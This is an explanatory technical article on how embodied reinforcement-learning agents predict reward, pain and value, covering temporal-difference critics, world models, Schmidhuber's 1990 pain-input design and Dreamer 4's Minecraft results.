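# Reward and pain signals as learned predictions in embodied agents

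## How an agent predicts reward, harm and value

An embodied agent is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a body, such as a robot arm, a walking robot or a self-driving car. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The designers decide what earns reward, and might give a delivery robot positive reward for reaching a door and negative reward for every second on the way and every collision with a wall. The negative reward for a collision is a pain signal, which means a number that represents harm and does not imply that the agent feels anything. An agent can receive a pain signal as negative reward, as in this example, or through a separate input.

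A pain signal arrives after the harm has happened. To avoid a collision, the agent must predict which movements will lead to one. It can learn to do this from experience, much as it can learn to predict what its camera will show after a left turn. The agent can predict either the next signal or the total of all future signals. It needs the total to choose well, but the total is much harder to learn to predict.

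### States, rewards and returns

At each time step the agent is in some state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, speed and battery charge. It takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. A real robot observes its state only indirectly, through camera images and joint readings, which a neural network usually compresses into a latent state, an internal description with far fewer numbers than the image. The policy is the rule or network that turns observations into actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in current robotics as typically taking the latest observation, sometimes with an instruction in plain language, and producing a short sequence of future actions.

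The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. At γ = 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about a third. At γ = 1, a reward has the same weight whenever it comes, which works as long as every run ends.

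Take a robot that has to cross a building. It gets +10 on reaching the goal, −1 for every step, and −20 for a collision, which ends the run. From its starting point it can go by a long route of 8 steps, which is safe, or by a short route of 4 steps with a blind corner, where it collides at step 2 with probability p. With γ = 1 the possible returns are these:

| Route | What happens | Probability | Return |
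|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Reaches the goal in 8 steps | 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Short | Reaches the goal in 4 steps | 1 − p | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Short | Collides at step 2 | p | −2 − 20 = −22 |

The short route gives an average reward of 6(1 − p) − 22p, or 6 − 28p, where p is the true probability of a collision. If p is 0.2, that average is 0.4, so the robot should take the long route, which gives 2, even though the short route would give 6 on four runs in five.

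The answer depends on numbers the designers chose. With a collision penalty of 10 instead of 20, the short route would be worth 2.4 and would be the better choice. Discounting can also change the answer. At γ = 0.9, the short route is worth about −0.90 and the long one about −0.91, because the goal at the end of the long route is far enough away to lose half its weight. A designer who wants the robot never to take a one-in-five risk of a crash may therefore prefer not to treat harm as a penalty subtracted from reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual alternative, in which harm is measured separately and the agent maximises reward while keeping expected total harm under a limit.

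### How a critic learns a value

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. The value of a state and an action together is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. A critic is a learned function, today nearly always a neural network, that predicts either kind of value.

The obvious way to train a critic is to let each run finish, add up the rewards, and move the prediction for every state along the way towards the total that followed it. This works, but it makes the agent wait until the end of a run to learn anything, and some runs are very long. Temporal-difference learning removes the wait. After a single step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves the prediction V(s) towards the target

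r + γV(s′),

that is, towards the reward just received plus the critic's own prediction for the next state. The full update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small step size. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. If it is positive, the step went better than the critic had predicted.

The blind corner illustrates the rule. One step into the short route, the robot is just before the corner. If it gets round, it has two more steps and the goal ahead, a value of 8, so the target is −1 + 8 = 7. If it collides, the run ends and the target is −1 − 20 = −21. At p = 0.2 these targets average 1.4, which is the correct value of that position. Subtracting 1 for the step that leads there gives 0.4, the value of the short route as a whole. No single run produces a target near 1.4, so even a correct prediction shifts after each run. With α = 0.1, a critic that starts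 at 1.4 drops to −0.84 after one collision or rises to 1.96 after one safe passage. The prediction needs many runs and a shrinking step size to settle, and if by chance few runs have ended in collisions, it will be too high.

Temporal-difference learning provably converges to the correct values when the policy is fixed and the values are stored in a table with one entry per state. There is no such general guarantee when a neural network estimates the values. Rawat lists this among the method's ongoing weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to settings that the programmer must choose.

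### Why values go out of date and rewards do not

An agent receives a reward at a definite moment, like a reading from a thermometer or a bumper switch, and can record it with the camera image from that moment. A network can then learn to predict the reward from the recording as it would any other reading. The reward doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. A step gives a reward of −1 and a collision gives −20, whether the agent then turns left, turns right or stops for good.

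A value is a prediction about the agent's whole future, so no sensor can measure it. It depends on how the agent will act. In the example, the starting point has a value of 0.4 for a robot whose policy is to take the short route and 2 for one whose policy is to go round, though the building, the rewards and the collision probability are the same for both.

A change of policy makes the value predictions wrong, even though the reward predictions remain correct. Suppose the robot has always taken the short route, and its critic has correctly learned that the starting point is worth 0.4. An engineer then switches the robot to the long route, which makes the starting point worth 2. Each prediction of a single reward still holds, but the critic's estimate is 1.6 too low until further training corrects it. Meanwhile, the error can lead to bad decisions. If the robot could also choose a different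 errand worth 1, it would choose that errand over the better long route, because the critic still values the starting point at 0.4.

In practice, training keeps changing the policy to improve it, so the critic always lags somewhat behind. Rawat points out that when a model learns only from value targets, nothing in its training keeps it accurate once the policy drifts from the one that produced those targets.

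Reward predictions also go wrong if the designers change the rewards, or if a new policy takes the robot to places where it has little data. Collecting more readings can correct these errors. But a critic's old training targets may be useless however many there are, because they describe the returns of a policy the robot no longer follows.

### World models and planners

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an action. Hou and colleagues define it for robotics as a predictive model of how a robot and its surroundings change under the robot's actions. In their formula, the model gives the probability of the next several states, given the current state, the planned actions and perhaps an instruction. They exclude video generators whose output looks plausible but does not depend properly on what the robot does.

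That formula has no term for reward. Rawat, writing from a reinforcement learning perspective, defines world models as learned predictors of both state transitions and rewards. The difference matters because if a model predicts only states, another part of the system must determine which predicted futures are good and which are harmful.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) builds on agents with a typical structure. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A reward head predicts the reward of a given step from the latent state, which is also the input to a critic. A policy network proposes actions. Running the dynamics network several times on its own output produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of future steps that the robot never takes, each with a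 predicted reward.

A planner compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. In the two-route example, a planner with a perfect model would value the long route at 2 and the short one at 0.4, and send the robot along the long one. If the model instead predicts a collision probability of 0.1 when the true one is 0.2, the planner values the short route at 6 − 2.8 = 3.2 and chooses it. The robot then collects 0.4 on average, 2.8 less than the model predicted and 1.6 less than the long route would have given.

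The robot's choice changes at p = 1/7, or about 0.143, where 6 − 28p = 2. An error in p doesn't affect the choice if the predicted and true values are on the same side of this threshold. A model that predicts 0.3 is as far from the truth as one that predicts 0.1, but its prediction gives the short route a value of −2.4, so the robot correctly goes round. A model could also get every wall's colour wrong without affecting the choice.

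However, a robot that always avoids the corner gathers no further evidence about it. If someone put up a mirror there and the collision probability fell to 0.1, the robot would go on losing 1.2 per run, and nothing in its experience would show it.

### Three ways to use a model

Song and colleagues sort methods that use a learned model into three groups. Some search over candidate actions when the robot has to act, some generate imagined data to train a policy, and some pass gradients back through the model.

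**Searching over candidates.** The planner proposes a number of action sequences, runs each through the model, and scores it by the predicted rewards. Since it cannot look ahead for ever, it stops after a few steps and lets the critic stand in for the rest. For a search three steps deep the score is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₃).

The last term can greatly change a route's score. Suppose the corner were perfectly safe, so that the short route was worth 6 and the long one 2. A planner that looked two steps ahead without a critic would score both at −2, because neither reaches the goal in that time. With a correct critic, the same search would score them at 6 and 2. In model predictive control, which robots normally use, the robot carries out only the first action after the search and then plans again from its new state.

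Fresh planning at every step lets the robot act on the latest version of the model, but it takes time. Each imagined step needs the result of the one before, so the calls to the model have to run one after another while the robot waits. Errors build up along the way as well. Song and colleagues give the standard bound: if the model is off by at most ε in one step, and stretches any difference between two states by a factor of at most L per step, then after k steps it can be off by

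ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With L = 1.2, the worst-case error is 5.4ε after the 4 steps of the short route and 16.5ε after the 8 steps of the long one. Actual errors may be much smaller, but these bounds explain why planners tend to simulate only a few steps ahead and use a critic to estimate the value of the rest.

**Training a policy on imagined rollouts.** A robot's policy can be trained with a learned model before the robot has to act. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as training on trajectories that a learned dynamics model generates and a learned reward model scores, without using the real environment during policy updates. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this background planning. The agent does the computation for looking ahead during training and afterwards acts quickly, without a search.

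The idea goes back to Dyna, a design that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its values from what just happened and stores the event in its model. It then uses the same temporal-difference rule to make extra updates on events drawn from the model. Rawat reports that in Sutton's maze, an agent with 50 extra updates per step came close to the best path in about three runs, while an agent with no extra updates needed about 25.

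Rawat also ran a version of the test in which the only gap in a wall moved to the other end after 1,000 of the 3,000 steps. Over thirty repetitions, the agent with 50 extra updates reached the goal 52 times on average, compared with 3.5 times for the agent without a model. But 42 of those 52 successes came in the first 1,000 steps. Once the gap moved, the stored model was wrong and the agent lost much of its advantage.

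Timor and colleagues show, for one common way of training policies, that random noise in the predicted rewards does not bias the direction of learning so long as it averages to zero. It only adds scatter, which more rollouts reduce. More rollouts would not correct the model that predicts p = 0.1, because a million imagined trips round its corner would still average 3.2. A policy that trains on those trips learns to take the short route. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which proposes a planning method, notes that agents of this type usually consult the world model only during training and then keep the policy fixed. Correcting the model to 0.2 would change a planner's next decision, but a fixed policy would need to train again.

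**Passing gradients back through the model.** A neural network is differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how much its output would change if one of its inputs changed slightly. If the dynamics, the reward head and the critic are all networks, the computer can trace the predicted return back through every imagined step to the actions, and calculate which small change in each action would raise the return. Suppose that steering a little wider at the blind corner lowers the predicted collision probability by 0.01. The predicted value of the short route then rises by 0.28, so the gradient points towards steering wider. Learning this by trial and error would take many imagined collisions.

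The computer can use the gradient to adjust the policy network during training or to adjust the actions when making a decision. *Dream-MPC* adjusts the actions, taking several candidate sequences from a policy and improving each with repeated small steps along the gradient. The problem is that the gradient contains one multiplying factor for every imagined step, so it explodes if the factors are mostly above 1 and shrinks toward zero if they are mostly below 1. With a factor of 0.8 at each step, only about a tenth of the gradient remains after ten steps.

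Song and colleagues avoid this problem with a model that predicts a whole block of future states in one pass, so the gradient passes through only one stage. On simulated humanoid robots, their agent had the highest average score of the methods compared, but with only three training runs per task.

Many agents combine these uses. Song and colleagues class Dreamer, a family of agents that learn inside their own world models, among the gradient methods, while *World Models* lists it under background planning. Both descriptions fit, because Dreamer uses gradients to train its policy on imagined rollouts. All three uses also push the agent towards whatever the model rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. This often leads to overestimation, where the predicted value is higher than the return the agent then obtains.

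### Four views and three questions

Researchers disagree about where predictions of reward and harm belong in an embodied agent. Some treat reward and pain as sensory inputs that the world model predicts along with all the others. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, for example, describes a design with input units for pain and pleasure. Others think only reward and value are worth predicting, and that the model can be wrong about everything else. A third group gives harm a separate predictor, so that a large enough reward cannot outweigh it. Still others would have designers set the basic costs by hand, so that learning cannot change them, and train a critic only to predict them.

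These views differ on whether good planning requires accurate predictions of what the sensors will show. They also differ on how an agent can learn to predict a harm it has rarely or never encountered, and on what goes wrong when a planner compares many candidates and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

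## Pain and pleasure as sensory inputs in Schmidhuber's 1990 design

In Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, pain and pleasure are inputs to the controller, the network that chooses the agent's actions. The controller has ordinary input units for sensor readings such as distance, plus a few extra units for pain and pleasure. A pain unit might read 0.8 after a hard bump and 0 the rest of the time. Each extra unit has a fixed desired value, which is 0 for pain. A second network, the model, learns to predict the next reading of every input unit, including the pain and pleasure units.

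Both networks are recurrent, meaning part of their activity feeds back into them at the next step and can serve as memory. An agent needs memory when its current readings leave out something important. For instance, a single reading of a pole's angle doesn't show which way the pole is swinging. "Non-Markovian" in the paper's title refers to such situations.

### Two errors and a four-step loop

Training reduces two errors. The model's error is the squared difference between each reading and its prediction, summed over all input units i and all time steps t:

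E(model) = Σₜ Σᵢ (yᵢ(t) − ŷᵢ(t))²

Here yᵢ(t) is the actual reading and ŷᵢ(t) the predicted one. The controller's error covers only the pain and pleasure units:

E(controller) = Σₜ Σₖ (cₖ − yₖ(t))²

where cₖ is the desired value of unit k. A pain reading of 0.8 adds 0.64 to this sum, and a reading of 0 adds nothing.

The model's error is straightforward to reduce because every prediction can be compared with a reading. The controller's error is harder to reduce because a bumper switch registers that the robot hit something, but not which change in steering would have prevented the collision. The model helps because a computer can pass gradients back through it to find how the predicted pain changes with each weight, or connection strength, in the controller.

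The program runs through the same loop at every time step:

1. The controller computes an action from its current and earlier inputs and outputs.
2. The agent carries out the action, and the environment produces new readings.
3. The model receives the old readings and the action, and predicts the new readings before they reach it.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights to improve the prediction, and the controller's weights to bring pain and pleasure closer to their desired values.

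In step 4, the program multiplies the gap between desired and actual pain by the model's estimate of how pain changes with a weight. Suppose the desired pain is 0, the actual pain is 0.8, the model estimates that pain rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the weight, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight then changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.04. In this basic form, a controller that has only pain units learns nothing from near misses. If the robot had narrowly missed the wall, the actual pain would have been 0 and the weight would not have changed, even if the model had predicted a crash.

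The same two networks can also learn without acting. Rawat describes a version that runs them together for a fixed number of imagined steps and changes the controller to lower the predicted pain. The controller can then learn from a predicted collision, if the prediction is right.

### Why the model predicts more than pain

A model that predicted only the next pain reading would be simpler, but harm often follows from an action several steps earlier. Suppose that turning the wheel by one degree at step 1 puts a robot 2 cm farther from a wall at step 2, and that each extra centimetre at step 2 lowers the pain at step 3 by 0.01. One degree of steering then lowers the later pain by 0.02. In symbols,

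∂pain₃/∂action₁ = ∂pain₃/∂position₂ × ∂position₂/∂action₁.

The second factor concerns position, not pain. Without a prediction of how position responds to steering, the calculation stops at step 2, and the program cannot attribute any of the pain to the steering at step 1. Schmidhuber therefore has the model predict the ordinary inputs as well. This reasoning applies only to inputs that link actions to later pain, so it would not justify predicting the colour of the wall.

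*Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) presents its algorithm as an extension of earlier work on training controllers through learned models, by Werbos, Jordan, Munro, Widrow, and Robinson and Fallside. Schmidhuber's main addition was to combine two recurrent networks that run continuously, can learn at the same time, and allow several kinds of pain. Some of the earlier systems modelled only the reinforcement. Munro's 1987 scheme, for example, used a single reinforcement number.

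Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, showed that a controller can learn from only a prediction of failure. Their controller had to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart along a short track. From the current state and action, their network predicted the inverse of the time until failure, which is 1 at failure and close to 0 when failure is far off. Because this prediction covers delayed effects, the program needs no intermediate predictions of position. Eighteen of twenty runs learned to balance the pole.

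However, such a prediction, like any value, goes out of date when the controller changes. Jordan and Jacobs therefore had to train both networks together and give the predictor a higher learning rate so that it could keep up. A network can learn beforehand how one push moves the cart, because that does not depend on the controller.

That difference had a large practical effect in Brody's *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models*, which added a separate model of the cart and pole to Jordan and Jacobs's design. Eight of eleven networks learned the task, most of them within 100 to 300 failures, while the original design needed 5,000 to 30,000 trials. Training the extra model took 200 seconds of simulated time, about half as long as training the whole system. The result supports Schmidhuber's case for predicting the other inputs, but four numbers describe the entire state in this task, and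 a camera image contains far more information that is irrelevant to harm.

### A critic with one output for each pain

The basic model predicts pain one step ahead. Schmidhuber also describes an extension in which the pain outputs predict the discounted sum of all future pain, while the remaining outputs still predict the next readings. For pain unit k, the error of the prediction is

eₖ(t) = ŷₖ(t) − γŷₖ(t+1) − yₖ(t+1),

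that is, the pain predicted now, minus the discounted prediction at the next step, minus the pain that arrives at the next step. This is the temporal-difference error with its sign reversed and pain in place of reward.

The critic in this design outputs a vector with one long-run prediction for each kind of pain, whereas earlier critics output a single number. Suppose a robot can hit a wall or tip over, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Its critic predicts 0.5 for the wall and 0.1 for tipping. One step later, with no pain received, it predicts 0.6 and 0. The error for the wall is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.04, so that prediction should rise. The error for tipping is 0.1, so that prediction should fall. A critic that predicted only the total would have an error of 0.06 and would lower its estimate, even though the predicted pain from the wall had increased.

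The controller is trained to reduce the sum of the squared pain predictions. It can learn from a near miss, because a high prediction changes its weights whether or not a collision follows. Squaring also means that training can favour a somewhat higher total of expected pain if it is spread across several kinds. For two kinds of pain, predictions of 0.8 and 0 give a squared sum of 0.64, while 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.32, even though the total is the same. Minimising the total would require a plain sum of the predictions.

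*One Big Net For Everything* (2018) revisits the idea of predicting several rewards alongside the sensory inputs, and describes a single network for both. Many current world models predict a reward along with images.

### The experiments

Two students, Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner, ran three experiments for the conference paper.

In the flip-flop task, the controller has to remember which of two signals came last. According to cybertronai's *flip-flop*, an unofficial modern reimplementation, the correct output is 1 after signal B and 0 after signal A, and any number of irrelevant signals may come in between. A pain unit becomes active whenever the output is wrong, but the controller is never given the correct answer. With three non-input units in the controller and four in the model, 20 of 30 runs reached an acceptable solution within 1,000,000 time steps.

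Runs that received the correct outputs directly learned much faster, which Schmidhuber attributes to the extra work the other runs had to do to discover the gradient. The cybertronai version, which used a modern optimiser and a model trained on random actions, solved the task in all ten of its runs. Its model predicted only pain, which was enough because the controller's output doesn't affect which signal comes next, so its actions can affect pain only directly. The flip-flop task therefore tests memory and learning from pain, but not prediction of the other inputs.

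In the pole-balancing experiment, the controller received the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not their velocities. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, and some with favourable starting positions lasted more than 3,000. The system never learned to balance the pole indefinitely. The best results came from replacing the learned model with the exact equations of motion, so they are better evidence that a controller can learn by using an accurate model than that the system can learn such a model.

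A modern attempt at the same problem suggests that the learned model is a serious obstacle. In cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov*, only one of ten runs at the default settings reached 1,000 steps. Progress stopped at about 150 steps unless the model was retrained on data from the improved controller. The programmers also replaced pain at the moment of failure with a penalty that grew steadily as the pole tilted or the cart moved away from the centre. They did this because learning from failure alone was far slower, since a signal that stays at zero until the pole falls gives the controller little guidance beforehand.

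In the third experiment, the controller also received the velocities, and the critic had four pain outputs, two for bumps against the ends of the track and two for falls of the pole. In all five runs, the controller had its first trial of over 30,000 steps within 750 failures. Schmidhuber compared this with Anderson's *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), where the longest trial lasted about 29,000 steps and came after more than 7,000 failures.

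Anderson's critic predicted a single failure signal, which was the same for all four accidents. The figure of 7,000 comes from a fairly good run. Anderson's ten runs had between 5,814 and 23,539 failures, with an average of about 11,000. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, reduced the average to 8,000 with better settings. Another comparison is Jameson (1990), *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, which trained a controller through a model and a critic with one output.

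| Source | What the critic predicts | Runs | Failures or trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, 1986 | One number, from the state | 10 | 5,814 to 23,539 |
| Anderson, 1987 | One number, from the state | 10 | 8,000 on average |
| Jordan and Jacobs | One number, from state and action | 20, of which 18 succeeded | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* | Four numbers, from state and action | 5, all successful | At most 750 |
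| Jameson | One number, through a model of the next state | 30, of which 6 succeeded | 860 on average in the successful runs |
| Brody | One number, through a model of the next state | 11, of which 8 succeeded | Mostly 100 to 300 |

Five runs are enough to rule out luck as the explanation for such a large gap. If the two methods were equally fast, the chance that all five of Schmidhuber's counts would fall below all ten of Anderson's would be 1 in 3,003. Five runs are much weaker evidence of reliability, because a method that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

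The comparison also cannot show that the four separate pains caused the improvement, because the two agents' controllers learned differently. Anderson's tried out pushes at random and made the successful ones more likely, while Schmidhuber's followed the slope of the predicted pain. Brody's networks also followed a slope, and they needed even fewer failures with a single number rather than four separate pains. Results in this task also depend heavily on the set-up. Anderson started each trial in a random position, sometimes with the pole already close to falling. Jameson notes that a 1983 system by Barto, Sutton and Anderson needed only about 70 trials. That system divided the possible states into 162 regions in advance and always started from the centre.

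Separate pains could still plausibly help, because each of the four predictions is easier to learn than their total. Anderson found that a critic without a hidden layer could not learn the task, because the danger is low in the middle and rises in both directions, which a weighted sum of the inputs cannot represent. A critic with a hidden layer could learn it, but only after thousands of failures. If the pains are separate, each prediction mostly rises in one direction. For example, the danger of hitting the left end grows as the cart moves left.

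Testing this would require running the same agent with one output and with four. cybertronai's *pole-balance-markov-vac* comes close. Its critic predicts two kinds of reward, and it succeeded in nine of ten runs, but its programmers list the comparison with a single output as future work.

### Where the two networks fail

Schmidhuber distinguishes two ways of training. In the sequential version, the model first learns from random examples of behaviour, and its weights then stay fixed while the controller learns. This is safer, but it fails if the environment changes much. In the parallel version, both networks learn at once, so the model can adapt to changes and concentrate on the situations the controller meets, but each network can also cause the other to learn the wrong thing.

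Errors in the model can push the controller in the wrong direction. The controller would follow the right gradient once the model became perfect, but training can get stuck before that happens, and Schmidhuber offers no solution. Still, an imperfect model is good enough if its gradient usually has a positive inner product with the true one, meaning that the two differ by less than a right angle.

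Schmidhuber describes a controller that moved a small artificial retina with about 40 inputs over a 512 by 512 pixel image to find part of an object. The model had no access to the image outside the retina's view and often predicted wrongly, but the controller still learned to find the target.

As the controller improves, it takes the agent into new situations. The model can forget what it learned about the old situations as it adjusts its weights to fit the new ones. For example, a robot that has learned to keep to the middle of corridors may lose its ability to predict what happens near the walls, an ability it will need the next time something pushes it off course.

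The controller and the model may deadlock, with the controller repeating a bad action and the model never getting the data that would reveal a better one. Suppose that driving straight on at a corner causes a pain of 0.5, swinging wide would cause only 0.1, and the model predicts 0.5 for every steering angle. The robot always drives straight on, so the only prediction it tests is correct and the model learns nothing. Because the predicted pain is the same at every angle, training doesn't change the controller either, and the robot keeps hitting the wall.

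Brody saw networks get stuck in this way and explained why it happens so easily. The controller computes its action from the state, so a predictor that receives both can be accurate for the actions the agent takes while making arbitrary use of the action input. The controller relies on the slope of the prediction with respect to the action, and that slope can be wrong.

Schmidhuber's remedy is to make the actions partly random. One unit of the controller sets the average action and another sets the amount of random variation around it, and training adjusts both. In the retina experiments, two networks could learn well together only with this randomness. He also proposes giving the controller extra reward wherever the model's predictions fail, so that the controller seeks out what the model has yet to learn.

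Randomness makes long-run prediction harder, because the prediction must also allow for the effects of future random actions. Brody avoided this by training the model in advance on states and actions from the whole range. This is easy in a simulation, but a real robot would have to try random actions in every kind of situation, including the ones that damage it.

Schmidhuber considers both gradients and critics impractical when a long time passes between an action and its consequences. Gradient methods spread the blame over all earlier states, while a critic passes it back one step at a time, and both tend to change the wrong states. Jameson's pole-balancing results show how much the number of steps matters. The controller succeeded in 6 of 30 runs when it acted 50 times a second and in 15 of 30 when it acted 25 times a second, although slower control makes the pole harder to balance. The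 cart takes just as long to drift to the end of the track at either rate, but at the slower rate fewer steps separate a bad push from the crash.

Jameson got better results by dividing the work between two controllers. One acted 50 times a second to hold the pole at a given angle, and the other chose that angle once every 40 steps to keep the cart near the centre. Nine of ten runs then succeeded. Schmidhuber tried a related idea with a network that proposes an intermediate goal between the start and the destination. The network helped a robot in a simple environment combine movements it had already learned, but it could propose only one goal per task.

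## Reward and value predictions inside today's generative world models

The model in Schmidhuber's 1990 design predicted a few dozen readings at most. Current world models predict video, and they are generative, meaning they can produce many plausible futures for the same situation. Two recent systems also predict reward or value. Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, attaches reward outputs to a model of the video game Minecraft and trains a policy on play generated by that model. Cosmos Policy, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and Stanford University, treats value as one more frame of a video and can use it to choose a robot's next movement.

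### How Dreamer agents learn from imagined rewards

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Dreamer agents as continually using real experience to improve the world model that produces their imagined rollouts.

Up to and including Dreamer 3, the world model was a recurrent network whose latent state had two parts. One was a memory of what had happened so far. The other was random and represented what the memory did not determine, such as what was behind a closed door. At each step, the network predicted the random part from its memory and the last action, then computed it again, also using the camera image. Training brought the two versions closer together so that the model could later run without images.

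The model uses this latent state to separately predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Predicting continuation is important for harm because a crash often ends the episode, and when it does, the agent never receives any reward the model predicts after the crash.

The critic learns from a target that combines predicted rewards with its own later predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this target, the λ-return (lambda-return), which with a factor for the end of an episode becomes

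Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁].

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary temporal-difference target. At λ = 1 it sums the predicted rewards in the rollout and uses the critic only to estimate the rewards after the last step.

Suppose the robot from the two-route example is just before the blind corner, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. In one imagined rollout it gets around the corner and the return over the rest of the trip is 8, but the critic wrongly values the position beyond the corner at 5. The temporal-difference target is −1 + 5 = 4. The λ-return is −1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 8 = 6.85, much closer to the correct value of 7.

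In another rollout the robot collides. The predicted reward is −21 and c is 0, so the target is −21 whatever the critic predicts. If the model predicted the penalty but not the end of the run, the target would include another 7.85 for a trip that can no longer happen, making it −13.15.

### Reward as a distribution over bins

A reward head could output a single number and learn by reducing its squared error. At the corner, where the reward is −1 four times in five and −21 otherwise, it would learn to predict the average, −5, a reward that never occurs. Large penalties would also dominate its training, because an error of 20 adds 400 times as much to the loss as an error of 1.

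Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 instead divide the possible rewards into bins and predict a probability for each. When a reward falls between two bins, the training target splits the weight between them. With bins at −25 and −15, for example, the target for a reward of −17 puts a weight of 0.2 on the first bin and 0.8 on the second, since 0.2 × (−25) + 0.8 × (−15) = −17. At the corner, the head can put a probability of about 0.8 near −1 and 0.2 near −21.

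The bins are close together near zero and far apart for large rewards. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which includes a reproduction of Dreamer 4, uses 255 bins between −10 and 10 on a compressed scale. This scale converts a reward x to ln(1 + |x|) and keeps the sign of x, so its ends correspond to rewards of about ±22,000. If the bins are evenly spaced on the compressed scale, neighbouring bins represent rewards about 0.08 apart near zero and about 1,670 apart at the ends. The same head can therefore learn a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1,000 without the designers rescaling them.

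However, the λ-return uses only one number per step. If that number is the average over the bins, the agent treats a one-in-five chance of −21, with −1 otherwise, the same as a certain loss of 5. To make the agent more cautious, a designer would have to use the bins directly.

### How Dreamer 4 adds rewards to a video model

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models. One part of their 2-billion-parameter world model compresses each video frame into tokens, which are short lists of numbers. Another part predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier frames and the actions. It does this by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The model needs only four steps per frame, so it can generate Minecraft in real time on one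 graphics processor.

Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns from videos and actions, without rewards.
2. The team adds extra tokens, the agent tokens, and trains outputs that read them to predict the human player's actions and the rewards, several steps ahead at once. Training on video prediction continues.
3. The transformer's weights stay fixed while the model imagines play from recorded starting points. The reward head scores this play, and only the policy and a new value head learn from it.

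The λ-return in the third phase includes a factor c for whether the episode continues, but Hafner and colleagues list outputs only for video, actions, rewards and values.

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention. In Dreamer 4, the agent tokens can attend to all the others, but no other token can attend to them, so the reward head can use the predicted scene without affecting it.

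This one-way arrangement matters because the agent tokens also carry the current task. In the recordings, players who are looking for diamonds find more of them than players who are cutting wood. If the scene tokens could use the task, the model might learn that the task of finding diamonds makes them appear. The policy would then train in an imagined world where searching anywhere turns up diamonds. The arrangement only limits what information the scene predictions can use, though. Training the reward head in the second phase still changes weights that it shares with those predictions.

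In half of the sequences used in the later phases, a player completes one of the tasks. The dynamics model learns only from the other half, a uniform sample of all the recordings, because it would otherwise imagine success too often.

In the third phase, the program compares the λ-return of each imagined action with the critic's prediction. It makes the action more likely if the return is higher and less likely if it is lower, while a further term keeps the policy close to the one that imitated human players. The program ignores the size of the difference, which lets one agent learn many tasks whose returns differ in scale. This would be a drawback with pain signals, because a serious collision and a wasted second could change the policy equally if both returns fell below the critic's prediction.

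### Diamonds from recordings alone

Mining a diamond in Minecraft requires collecting wood, finding iron and crafting a series of tools in the right order. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The Dreamer 4 agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game. Its reward for each of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, was 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, based on event labels in the recordings. During the test, the agent followed a fixed list of tasks leading to the diamond.

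Hafner and colleagues compared the full agent with three agents that only imitated the human players. One started from random weights, one from Gemma 3 (a Google model trained on images and text), and one from the Dreamer 4 world model. Each agent played 1,000 games of 60 minutes, and the table shows in how many games it reached each item.

| Item | Imitation from random weights | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from the world model | Full Dreamer 4 |
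|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns differ only in the third phase, so comparing them shows the effect of training on predicted rewards. This training makes almost no difference to the stone pickaxe, but it raises the rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cuts the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The full agent got diamonds in seven games and the other agent got none. If the two agents were equally good, the chance that all seven diamonds would go to the full agent would be 1 in 128.

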